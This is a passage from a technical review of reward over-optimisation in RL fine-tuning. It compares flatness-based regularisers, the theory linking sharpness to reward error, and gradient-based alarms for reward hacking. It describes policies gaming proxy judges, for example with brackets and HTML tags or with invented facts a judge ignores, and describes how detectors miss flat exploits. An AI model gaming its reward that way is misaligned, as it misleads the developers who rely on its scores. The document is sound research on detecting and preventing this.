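where the last factor sums the reward's curvature over all the weights. Curvature at the top of a peak is negative, and more so the sharper the peak, so the average falls even where the gradient is zero. Unlike GR, evolution strategies still register the sharpness of an exploit at its exact top. They also score what the perturbed models actually write.

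In tests with a model of about 7 billion parameters, $\sigma$ was 0.001 or 0.0015. The smaller value is not comparable to GR's $\varepsilon$, although the two look the same. Noise of 0.001 on each of 7 billion weights produces a total shift of length more than 80, while GR's maximum is 0.01. However, almost all of that shift is in directions unrelated to the reward's gradient, and the typical shift along any single direction is only 0.001.

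Qiu and colleagues suggest that this noise smooths a jagged reward surface, and that a hacked solution is hard to reach because it usually lacks good solutions around it. This is the narrow-peak hypothesis applied to weights. They say the smoothing hypothesis still needs direct evidence. It is also unclear how closely 30 random directions can estimate an average over billions of dimensions, and they leave open why such a small population is enough.

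### Computing costs

How much a second gradient slows training depends on how long the rest of each training step takes. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on the MATH set of competition problems, with eight GH200 processors, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per step. The update itself took 60 milliseconds without GR and 150 milliseconds with it, including the time to save and restore the weights, so GR added only about 1.2% to the total time. Having the perturbed policy generate fresh replies would have nearly doubled the total.

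Direct reward backpropagation can't save time in the same way. Its gradient passes through the image, so RSA-FT must generate a new image with the shifted weights to compute the gradient there. Suppose a generator takes 50 denoising steps, training backpropagates through only the last one, and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, as in Karakida and colleagues' count. Ignoring the reward model, an ordinary update takes as much compute as 52 forward steps, and an RSA-FT update takes as much as 104. With backpropagation through all 50 steps, the figures are 150 and 300, so the compute doubles in both cases. Shifting only the image takes much less compute because the generator produces one image and only the reward model needs a second pass.

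| Method | Extra work per update | Does the proxy score outputs from shifted weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift alone | a second pass through the reward model | no |
| RSA-FT | a second image, score and backward pass | yes |
| GR with reused replies | a second gradient on the same text | no |
| Reference resets | the KL penalty's usual pass through the reference model | no |
| Evolution strategies | a full set of replies from each of 30 models, but no backward pass | yes |

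Resets take more compute than the table suggests because they require many updates. Longer rounds gave better results, but Ackermann and colleagues found that 400 updates per round took too much compute and settled on 200. By contrast, evolution strategies generate a lot of text but need little memory. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seeds that recreate each copy's noise, and they alter the model one layer at a time, so each process needs little more memory than the model itself.

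Training with GR can also take less time overall. In three runs on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GR reached its stopping point after 22.1, 8.5 and 17.3 minutes, compared with 29.9, 41.1 and 19.8 minutes with a KL penalty. On the grade-school maths problems, training with GR and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and reached about the same accuracy as training without GR but with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which took 88 minutes.

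## What the theory proves about flatness and reward accuracy

Ideally, Ackermann and colleagues would train a policy to maximise its proxy reward minus a multiple of the Bradley-Terry loss on its own outputs, which would keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. Computing that loss requires new human comparisons, so they subtract a multiple of the squared gradient norm instead. They argue that this penalty favours flat maxima in the space of policy weights, where a small change to the output lowers the reward only slightly, so the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different proxy scores. If similar outputs are about equally good, any such pair means the proxy has misjudged at least one of them.

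### From a small gradient to a flat maximum

The first step is informal. The expected reward at two nearby settings of the weights differs by at most the distance between them times the largest gradient norm on the line joining them, so if the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood, the reward there is nearly constant. But GR only measures the gradient at the current weights and at one point close by, and the gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, however narrow. GR may well discourage training from climbing steep slopes, but Ackermann and colleagues don't prove that it ends at a flat maximum.

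The rest of the argument uses a definition with a radius. For a prompt $s$, a maximum $\theta^*$ is flat with radius $\mathcal{E}$ and tolerance $d$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\theta^*}}[R(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\theta^*+\epsilon}}[R(s,a)] \le d \quad \text{for every shift } \|\epsilon\|\le\mathcal{E}.$$

Lee and Yoon's original version sets $d$ to zero. The definition applies to a single prompt, whereas GR penalises the gradient of the reward averaged over all prompts. If a weight shift raises the reward on one prompt and lowers it by the same amount on another, the average is flat even though the reward on each prompt is not.

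### From weights to outputs

The next step assumes a Gaussian policy, whose output is a mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ plus random noise $Z$ with a fixed covariance. A small weight shift $\epsilon$ moves the mean by about $M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the Jacobian matrix of the mean with respect to the weights. The noise distribution stays the same, so shifting the weights is roughly equivalent to adding $M\epsilon$ to each output of the original policy. If no weight shift within the radius lowers the expected reward by more than $d$, then no output shift that those weight shifts can produce does either. Lee and Yoon proved this for $d=0$, and Ackermann and colleagues extended it to small positive values.

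Both papers give the radius of safe output shifts as

$$D \le \|M\|\,\mathcal{E} + O(\mathcal{E}^2).$$

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the safe radius is large. Suppose outputs have two dimensions and $M$ stretches weight shifts by a factor of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. With $\mathcal{E}=0.01$, the formula allows a $D$ of up to 0.1. But the permitted weight shifts move the output by at most 0.001 in the weak direction, so they don't cover larger output shifts in that direction. If $M$ is also assumed to have full row rank, the weights can move the mean output in every direction. The safe radius is then above zero, but it depends on the weakest direction and could be tiny.

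Lee and Yoon also suggest, without proof, that flatness protects a policy against slight changes in the reward function. If a change alters each output's reward by at most 0.1, every policy's average reward changes by at most 0.1, whether the policy is flat or not. Flatness could help when a change moves a reward peak slightly sideways. In over-optimisation, however, the proxy reward may give a high score to something with no true value.

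### From robust outputs to few sharp pairs

Call two outputs a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other and their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Ackermann and colleagues' first proposition limits how often the policy produces such pairs. It assumes that the proxy is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. With

$$G = \frac{d}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\Big),$$

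and provided that $K/\delta > G$, the proposition gives

$$P(\text{sharp pair}) \le 2\,P(\|Z\| > r).$$

The proof first bounds the slope of the reward at the mean output by $G$. The first two terms of $G$ bound the slope of the reward averaged over the policy's noise. If that slope were steeper, moving a distance $D$ straight downhill would lower the averaged reward by more than $d$, because smoothness prevents the slope from levelling off quickly. The third term covers the difference between the slope of the averaged reward and the slope of the reward itself. Within a distance $r$ of the mean, the slope is then at most $G+\kappa r = K/\delta$, which is too gentle for a sharp pair, so at least one of the pair's two outputs must lie farther than $r$ from the mean.

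The bell-shaped peaks from the previous section show when this bound is informative. On the true peak, which has height and width 1, $\kappa$ is 1. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward drops by no more than 0.01 within a distance of 0.1, then $G$ is about 0.23, and at most 1.4% of pairs have a slope above 0.5.

The narrow false peak, with height 1.5 and width 0.05, has a $\kappa$ of 600. With the same noise, the last term of $G$ alone is about 48, while the steepest slope on the peak is about 18, so the proposition rules out only pairs steeper than any on the peak. It would constrain this peak only if the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.038, which is less than the peak's width. The guarantee is therefore strongest for proxies that have no narrow peaks.

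### From sharp pairs to Bradley-Terry error

The second proposition brings in the true reward. It assumes that $R^*$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $K > L\delta$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}(R) - \mathcal{L}_{BT}(R^*) \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The left side is the excess loss, the part of the Bradley-Terry loss that a perfect reward would avoid.

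Suppose $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and 10% of a policy's pairs are sharp. The true rewards in a sharp pair differ by at most 0.5, so people prefer the better output at most 62.2% of the time. The proxy rewards differ by more than 2, so the proxy predicts that people will prefer one of the outputs more than 88.1% of the time. This prediction is wrong by at least 0.258, which by Pinsker's inequality adds at least $2\times0.258^2\approx0.133$ to the loss on that pair. Since 10% of pairs are sharp, the excess loss over all pairs is at least about 0.013.

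That is small, since a proxy that predicts an even split for every pair has a total loss of 0.693. The inequality is also somewhat loose, and an exact calculation for the same case gives a minimum of 0.022. When 10% of pairs are sharp, the formula can't give more than 0.05, even with an arbitrarily large $K$ and a true reward that doesn't vary.

The two propositions together need five assumptions:

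| Assumption | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian policy, fixed covariance | The output is a mean plus noise of constant spread | Text consists of discrete tokens |
| Full-rank Jacobian | The weights can move the mean output in any direction | Some directions may need very large weight shifts |
| Smooth proxy | The proxy's slope changes gradually | Rules and judges' marks jump |
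| Lipschitz true reward | Similar outputs are about equally good | One digit can make an answer wrong |
| Bradley-Terry preferences | Choices depend only on the gap in true reward | Tasks scored by a rule have no recorded choices |

The Gaussian assumption is more realistic for image generators, because many of them add Gaussian noise at each denoising step, although the finished images don't follow a Gaussian distribution. The error bound is the more general result because it doesn't require a Gaussian policy or a smooth proxy. It would therefore apply to text if there were a suitable measure of distance.

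### Few sharp pairs, large error

The first proposition gives an upper bound on the share of sharp pairs, and the second gives a lower bound on the error they cause. Neither gives an upper bound on the error. Ackermann and colleagues write that making sharp pairs rarer or less severe gives a policy with a smaller excess loss, but under these propositions only the lower bound must shrink.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good, with true and proxy rewards both equal to 1. The other half come from a broad false peak, with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. The good and bad outputs are far apart, so there are no sharp pairs and the lower bound is zero. Half of all pairs contain one good and one bad output, and in these people would choose the good output 73% of the time, while the proxy predicts 38%. Averaged over all pairs, the excess loss is about 0.13, ten times that of the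 policy with 10% sharp pairs.

If training then moves the whole policy onto the false peak, every output has a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. The proxy predicts that people will split evenly between any two outputs, and they do, because the outputs are equally bad. The excess loss falls to zero, which makes the proxy perfectly accurate by this measure, even though the policy produces only the exploit. The loss measures only how well the proxy ranks the policy's current outputs against one another, so an error that they all share doesn't affect it. Even a proof that flatness keeps the excess loss low would therefore not rule out over-optimisation.

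Ackermann and colleagues' warning about flat but wrong maxima applies to both of these cases. They add that if a proxy has such maxima, watching the gradient norm during training could mislead developers. They say they don't know of any such proxy, but they still advise developers to consider the possibility in new settings and to monitor other kinds of reward hacking separately.

The theory partly answers the doubt raised in *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*. It gives a reason to expect hacks to be sharp when they score very differently from outputs close to them, but that reason doesn't apply to a style that earns a high score in all its variants.

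### Distances between texts

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two replies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a measure based on meaning. Under that kind of measure, a wrong answer and the same answer with extra brackets would be very close, so a judge that scored them very differently would create a sharp pair. The argument fits their bracket exploit well.

It fits less well when one detail decides whether a reply is right. "The answer is 42" and "the answer is 43" are nearly the same sentence, and many representations would put them close together, yet one may be correct and the other wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points and these replies lie within $\delta$ of each other. Then $L\delta$ is at least 2, and the error bound only applies to pairs whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. If the proxy runs from 0 to 2, the bound applies to no pairs.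 A distance that put 42 far from 43 would solve this, but it would have to reflect which differences affect correctness.

Ackermann and colleagues consider a distance between replies based on meaning reasonable, but grant that one could argue that only a unique answer in a specific format should earn any reward, which would make the true reward discontinuous. For reasoning tasks, they rely on their experimental results. GR only shifts weights, so it doesn't need a distance between replies. Only the proof uses one, so the method could work on text even though the proof doesn't cover it. Kim and colleagues, who apply SAM to reasoning models, also say that it is not straightforward to identify how flatness-aware training steers a language model.

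### The same policy with different sharpness

A more general objection is that networks with different weights can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, by measures based on second derivatives, without changing the function the network computes.

If a network multiplies a positive input by two weights in turn, its output depends on the weights only through their product. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give identical outputs and zero loss. A worst-case weight shift of length 0.05 raises the loss by about 0.0025 at $(1, 1)$ and about 0.125 at $(10, 0.1)$, so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

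The propositions partly avoid the objection. For a given tolerance, the flat radius at $(10, 0.1)$ is about a seventh of its value at $(1, 1)$, but the Jacobian is about seven times as large, so the corresponding range of output shifts is the same. GR's penalty has no such correction. By the chain rule, a Gaussian policy's weight gradient is $M^\top$ times the slope of the average reward over outputs. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the outputs less responsive to the weights, without making the reward over outputs any less steep.

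The best reply is probably that reward training starts from one set of weights and usually changes them only a little. Extreme rescaling is therefore unlikely within one run, so a change in the gradient norm during that run may still be meaningful. Comparing sharpness across models is much riskier.

Some measures of sharpness don't change under such rescaling, but they don't settle whether flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two of them to compare image classifiers trained with and without common aids such as weight decay, altered copies of the training images, and SAM. The networks trained with these aids often ended in sharper minima but still did better on unseen images. In small artificial tasks, networks that classified perfectly could still become sharper as the boundary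 between the classes grew tighter. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness partly reflects how complex the learned function is. They don't claim that sharp minima are always better, and among networks trained without the aids, those in flatter minima had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

These results concern generalisation in supervised learning, which Ackermann and colleagues' argument doesn't use. They still matter for the argument's first step, because they show that SAM can reach a sharper solution than ordinary training. So if a SAM-like method reduces reward hacking, flatness may not be the reason.

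### Flat surfaces and slow learning

A flat reward surface can also mean that the policy has little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's replies to the same prompt. If the replies that the policy is likely to write all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives are then small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

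$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Unlike the propositions on flatness, the theorem covers ordinary language models that generate one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks replies, not on how far apart it scores them. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible reply, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate proxy by shrinking the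 gaps between the true scores while keeping their order, which gave a variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies, including one with a variance of 0.63 and 66% accuracy on the policy's own replies. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate proxies and could fall because of reward hacking.

A small gradient norm can therefore mean either that the policy has reached a broad maximum or that the proxy gives the policy's replies nearly equal rewards. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 leaves the ranking of replies unchanged and cuts the squared gradient norm to a hundredth, without improving the policy. Gradient norms are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale.

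Low variance slows reward hacking, but it slows improvement in the true reward too. Razin and colleagues' theorem holds for any reward function, including the negative of the true reward, so it also sets a minimum time before the true reward can fall by a fixed amount. A strong KL penalty is likewise criticised for delaying improvement along with damage.

One can reasonably defend GR against Razin and colleagues' result, which concerns flatness at the start of training. Ackermann and colleagues want flatness at the end, and their objective still rewards higher scores during training.

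### Closeness in noise, weights and images

The Jacobian in Ackermann and colleagues' argument illustrates a wider problem, that a small distance in one space can correspond to a large distance in another. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a technique that raises a picture's reward by adjusting the random noise an image generator starts from, without changing the generator's weights. An existing method, DNO, tries to prevent reward hacking by penalising unlikely noise. When Zhai and colleagues used it to maximise an aesthetic score, the score for animal pictures rose from 5.4 to 9.0, but a picture meant to show a fly did not contain one.

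They state as a proposition that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. The proof uses a toy generator that multiplies its input by a number $w$ at each of $T$ steps and adds fresh noise with variance $v$. For two starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{w^{2T}(w^2-1)}{2v\,(w^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

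With 50 steps, $v=1$ and starting points 0.1 apart, the divergence is about 0.001 for $w=1.1$ and about 0.5 for $w=10$. Since $w$ can be arbitrarily large, no single limit on the noise radius works for every generator. For any fixed $w$, however, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting points come together, so the proposition does not show that every small change in noise is dangerous. To address the problem, Zhai and colleagues directly penalise an estimate of the change in the image distribution.

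Kim and Sim say that flattening the reward over images also protects against worst-case weight shifts. This holds to first order, because a small weight shift $\epsilon$ changes the image by $M\epsilon$. If the reward is flat for all image shifts up to length $D$, it is also flat for weight shifts up to about $D/\|M\|$. The reverse doesn't follow, because small weight shifts reach only some of the nearby images. The same radius can therefore be a strict test over images and a weak one over weights, or vice versa.

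### Neighbourhoods made of policies

One way to avoid arbitrary distances between weights is to define a neighbourhood by how much the policy's behaviour changes. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, do this for agents that must avoid dangerous actions while they learn. Like SAM, SHAPO computes a second gradient at shifted weights where the expected return is worse. It chooses them from the policies within a small KL divergence of the current one, using the approximation

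$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top F\epsilon \le \delta_{\text{KL}},$$

where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly each weight shift changes the policy's action probabilities. A shift that changes behaviour a lot uses up more of the allowance than one that changes it little. Rescaling the weights in the way that Dinh and colleagues described changes $F$ to match, so it doesn't alter the neighbourhood.

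To interpret the shift statistically, Mani and colleagues assume that limited data leaves the right weights uncertain, with a normal distribution around the current weights and a covariance of $F^{-1}/n$ after $n$ independent observations. They also treat the return as linear near the current weights. They then prove that, among all weights whose return is in the worst 5% of this distribution, SHAPO's shifted weights are the most likely, provided that $\delta_{\text{KL}} = 1.645^2/(2n)$. A $\delta_{\text{KL}}$ of 0.005 therefore corresponds to about 270 independent observations. In practice, $n$ is hard to estimate because an agent's successive experiences are correlated, so they tune $\delta_{\text{KL}}$ by hand.

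The SHAPO paper also works out the effect on individual actions for a simple Gaussian policy with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. At $\delta_{\text{KL}}=0.005$, an action three units from the mean gets about 30% more weight than in ordinary training if it was worse than average, and about 24% less if it was better. This weighting makes sense for avoiding rare accidents. With a faulty proxy, it would slow the learning of a rare exploit, because the proxy scores the exploit above average, but it would slow the learning of a rare good answer by the same amount. SHAPO's proof covers uncertainty in the policy's parameters and assumes the reward is correct.

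FRPO, the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues for preserving safety training, considers every output distribution $Q$ within an average KL divergence $\rho$ of the policy, whether or not any weight shift could produce it. They prove that the lowest average reward in this neighbourhood is

$$\min_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[r] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(s,a)/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

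The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\lambda}$, so low-scoring outputs become more common. The result does not require a distance between outputs, a Gaussian policy or a smooth reward, so it applies directly to text. In training, Sabbaghi and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter. Smaller values give more weight to low-scoring outputs.

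The guarantee applies to whatever reward the developers supply. Suppose an honest policy scores 1 on 90% of its replies and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.9. With $\rho=0.41$, the worst distribution raises the share of failures from 10% to 45%, and the average falls to 0.55. A policy that repeats an exploit with a constant proxy reward of 0.8 loses nothing, because every distribution over its outputs also scores 0.8. The exploit would therefore score higher under FRPO's objective, although the honest policy would score higher under ordinary training. If a policy has already learned a reliable exploit, the same objective would help preserve the exploit during later fine-tuning.

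A guarantee against a faulty proxy has to cover other possible rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that maximising a reward together with a suitable regulariser, a term that depends only on the policy's behaviour, is equivalent to optimising against an adversary who can replace the reward with a worse one but incurs a penalty for doing so. The choice of regulariser determines the penalty for each possible change. The theorem concerns errors in the reward and doesn't involve sharpness. It helps only if the changes that would turn the proxy into the true reward carry a small penalty, and developers can't check this without knowing where the proxy is wrong.

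## Does measured sharpness track reward error during training?

The proofs don't establish whether the exploits that real models find are sharp, so the case for flattening depends partly on measurement. Kim and Sim measured sharpness while training an image generator, and Ackermann and colleagues did the same with language models. Both found that higher sharpness went with lower quality. Only one experiment, in which Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of GR, provides much more than correlational evidence.

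### Sharpness and preference scores for images

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, sending the gradient through only the last denoising step. During training they tracked a one-step estimate of reward sharpness. To compute it, they shifted each generated image a distance $\rho$ against the reward's gradient, scored it again and averaged the drop in reward.

Since people could not rate the images throughout training, Kim and Sim used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, in place of human preference. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so a linear relationship with sharpness would account for about 64% of the variation in PickScore and 45% in ImageReward.

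These figures come from a single training run, during which both sharpness and the preference scores drift. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each series is a steady trend, upwards in one and downwards in the other, and that the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation would be −0.8 even if sharpness had no effect on quality. The number of training steps might predict PickScore as well as sharpness does.

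PickScore and ImageReward also have faults, and Kim and Sim acknowledge that the comparison is only meaningful if the reward models have different weaknesses. An exploit that raised all three scores would look like an improvement. The correlation is also with image quality rather than with the error in HPSv2. If HPSv2 gives a bad picture a low score, quality is low but the reward is accurate.

Another reason for caution is that Kim and Sim kept the one-step estimate because it correlated best with preference, and choosing a measure this way tends to inflate the correlation. Its stronger correlation is also a little awkward for their explanation. A search with several steps should usually come closer to the true worst case, so if worst-case sharpness were what mattered, one would expect the multi-step estimate to correlate at least as well.

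### Three curves in a summarisation task

Ackermann and colleagues measured reward error more directly. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, they replaced the human annotators with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, Skywork-Reward. The gold model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a smaller proxy reward model. Because the gold model could also label new summaries at any point in training, they could keep measuring the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss as the policy changed.

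They trained Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, using GRPO and reference resets. Besides the gradient norm and the Bradley-Terry loss, they tracked the sharpness of the expected reward $J$ over the policy's weights. For this they applied 32 random shifts $\epsilon_i$ to the weights and recorded the largest drop:

$$S(\theta) = \max_{i \le 32}\,\big[J(\theta) - J(\theta+\epsilon_i)\big].$$

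After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss fell together.

Because the pattern repeats, it is better evidence than one long drift would be. But after each reset the policy changes quickly and then settles, so all three quantities could simply depend on how fast the policy is changing. The KL penalty also makes the gradient norm harder to interpret, because on a plateau the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's.

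The random shifts partly address that problem, because the drop they measure need not fall with the gradient norm. In a space of a billion dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Even the best aligned of 32 random shifts would typically have only about a 15,000th of its length along the gradient, so the measured drop mostly reflects curvature.

The maximum of 32 estimates is also biased, however, because each estimate of $J$ comes from a limited sample of summaries. Even if no shift had any effect, the largest apparent drop would be about two standard errors above zero. The standard error shrinks as the rewards for the policy's summaries become more similar, so the surface could appear to flatten when it has not.

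The loss curve is similarly hard to interpret because it shows total loss, while the theory concerns excess loss. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a perfect reward has a loss of 0.58 when the better summary in each pair leads by 1 point of true reward, and 0.19 when it leads by 3 points. The total can therefore fall just because the pairs become easier to rank. This probably doesn't explain the result, though, because reward training tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which makes pairs harder to rank.

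In another comparison on this task, Ackermann and colleagues also found that, at the same Bradley-Terry loss, runs with resets reached a higher gold reward than a run without them. Something other than the proxy's average accuracy must have contributed to that advantage.

### When a language model is the judge

In the grade-school maths experiment, where brackets and HTML tags raised the judge's scores, Ackermann and colleagues could measure quality reliably by checking final answers against the answer key. In the run without regularisation, the gradient norm started to rise at about the time reward hacking began, and true accuracy then collapsed.

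This is what the narrow-peak hypothesis predicts, but a policy that is learning any rewarding new habit can produce the same pattern. Suppose the policy uses an exploit with probability $p$, controlled by a single adjustable number (the log-odds), and that the exploit scores 2 points more than the alternative. The gradient with respect to that number is

$$2p(1-p).$$

The gradient is about 0.02 when the policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.02 again at 99%, so it is as small after the policy has adopted the exploit as it was at the start. An honest technique worth 2 extra points would give the same values. In this example, a large gradient means that the policy is in the middle of a change, which could be good or bad.

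An exploit can take many forms in real replies, and a policy that keeps finding new ones could have a high gradient norm for much longer. Even so, the judge experiment can't distinguish a sharp exploit from one the policy is learning quickly.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

The best evidence that GR affects reward error comes from an experiment in which Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the summarisation task at several regularisation strengths $\gamma$. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold model and found that stronger regularisation gave a lower loss. With strong GR, the loss even fell below its value before reward training, which they did not see with a KL penalty or resets.

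Drift over time can't explain differences between runs that vary only in $\gamma$. GR also can't have worked merely by holding the policy back, because a policy that never moved would keep its starting loss. GR apparently led the policy towards summaries that the proxy ranked more accurately than the kind the proxy was trained on.

That supports the claim that GR improves reward accuracy, but it doesn't establish that flatness is the reason. Changing $\gamma$ also changes how quickly the policy learns, which features of a summary it learns first, and how varied its summaries are, any of which could affect the loss.

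The lowest loss is also not necessarily the best target. In a separate comparison with Pythia 1B, the win rate peaked at 58.4% with $\gamma = 0.001$ and fell to 47.6% at $\gamma = 0.01$, with one run per setting. If accuracy also improves steadily with $\gamma$ in this comparison, the strongest setting must lose more from slower or poorer learning than it gains from an accurate proxy.

### Separating cause from shared drift

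For images, the simplest test would use a single checkpoint, so that differences in training time could not affect the result. Researchers could measure the sharpness at many images from that checkpoint and ask people to compare images with similar HPSv2 scores. If sharpness indicates reward error, people should prefer the images at flatter points. A weaker test would use the existing run but correlate the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the levels, which removes most of a steady trend.

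A useful test for language models would compare policies from many runs with different random seeds, matched on proxy reward and KL divergence from the starting policy. If the sharper policies still had lower true reward, neither the amount of optimisation nor the distance from the starting policy could explain the difference.

Researchers could also manipulate sharpness more selectively. A control run could shift the weights as far as GR does, but in a random direction, and leave everything else unchanged. Another run could use a negative $\gamma$, which favours steep regions. If the sharpness account is right, the random shift should bring no benefit and the negative $\gamma$ should increase reward error. Measuring sharpness in every run would show whether the policies with the smallest errors were also the flattest.

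### Gradient norm as a warning sign

Even if sharpness doesn't cause reward error, the gradient norm might be a useful warning sign. Training software already computes it at every step. In the judge experiment, it would have given developers a reason to inspect the replies while the judge's marks were still rising.

It would also give false alarms. In the summarisation run, the gradient norm jumped after every reset, just when the proxy reward was improving fastest, and training with resets produced better policies than a standard KL penalty. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that its variant of GRPO has higher gradient norms than ordinary GRPO, with occasional sharp spikes. The paper attributes them to useful learning from batches that ordinary GRPO wastes, those in which all replies to a prompt have the same score. An alarm threshold chosen for one algorithm may therefore be wrong for another.

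Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reward training, treats spikes in the gradient norm as a sign of coming instability in general. In one example, a clipping range copied from GRPO to a related algorithm produced a gradient norm of about a million on the first step. A sudden fall in the norm can mean that every reply in a group has the same score. For reward hacking, Verma instead recommends watching for a steady or rising reward together with a rising KL divergence and a falling score from an independent judge.

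In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing gradients as a detector. For each reply, they compute the gradient that would make the model more likely to write it again, using small adapters added to five layers. They compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers and rescale it to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its norm. They then sort the replies into two clusters with an algorithm and use a strong language model to identify which cluster contains the hacking, based on 16 typical replies from each.

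On multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing, the method reached an F1 score of around 80%. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are real cases of hacking with the share of real cases flagged. A language model that read the replies for signs of hacking scored about 40%. On programming problems with leaked hints, the method scored about 80% and the language model about 10%. The method's performance dropped sharply on maths problems once hacking had become dominant, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size.

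The norm that the method discards would have been much less useful. Wang and colleagues report these averages and standard deviations:

| Task and training step | Hacked replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 0.33 ± 0.45 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| Logic, step 10 | 0.36 ± 0.42 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| Maths, step 5 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Maths, step 10 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |

The norms separate hacked replies from other replies most clearly on maths at step 10. If the norms there follow bell curves, a randomly chosen hacked reply has a larger norm than a randomly chosen other reply only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

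This result does not contradict Ackermann and colleagues, because they measured the policy gradient for a whole batch, with each reply weighted by its reward relative to the baseline. The norm of a batch gradient depends on how closely the individual gradients align. Eight vectors of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they point the same way, but about 0.35 if they are mutually perpendicular. If the gradients of hacked replies share a direction, as the clusters suggest, they could raise the batch norm even though their individual norms are ordinary. Wang and colleagues therefore show that gradients carry information about hacking, but not that hacked replies lie on sharp peaks.

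More seriously, the alarm can miss flat exploits, as Ackermann and colleagues warn. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that heavy optimisation pushes a policy into the proxy's "null space", meaning changes in behaviour that do not affect the score. If a judge ignores invented facts, a policy can invent more of them without changing its proxy reward, so their number contributes nothing to the reward's gradient, however much harm they do.

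*Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes an alarm that doesn't depend on sharpness. It divides the rate of progress on held-out data by the rate of progress in training. A ratio near 1 is healthy, and a ratio falling towards 0 indicates hacking. With four replies per prompt, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the models tested, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The alarm requires a held-out score that is more trustworthy than the proxy. If the same faulty judge scores replies to both sets of prompts, an exploit that works equally well on both leaves the ratio at 1.

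Reliable detection still requires some independent judgement of quality, and the gradient norm could help developers decide when to collect it. If the norm rises well above its usual level for that stage of the run, they could gather 200 new human comparisons of the policy's current outputs. That would be enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often the proxy agrees with people.

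## Training experiments with image generators

Kim and Sim tested flattening directly by training image generators with and without RSA-FT, which perturbs both the generated image and the generator's weights. RSA-FT raised the training reward and both held-out metrics in every comparison, but the gain was large in only one case. Better optimisation could explain most of the gain.

### Generators, rewards and prompts

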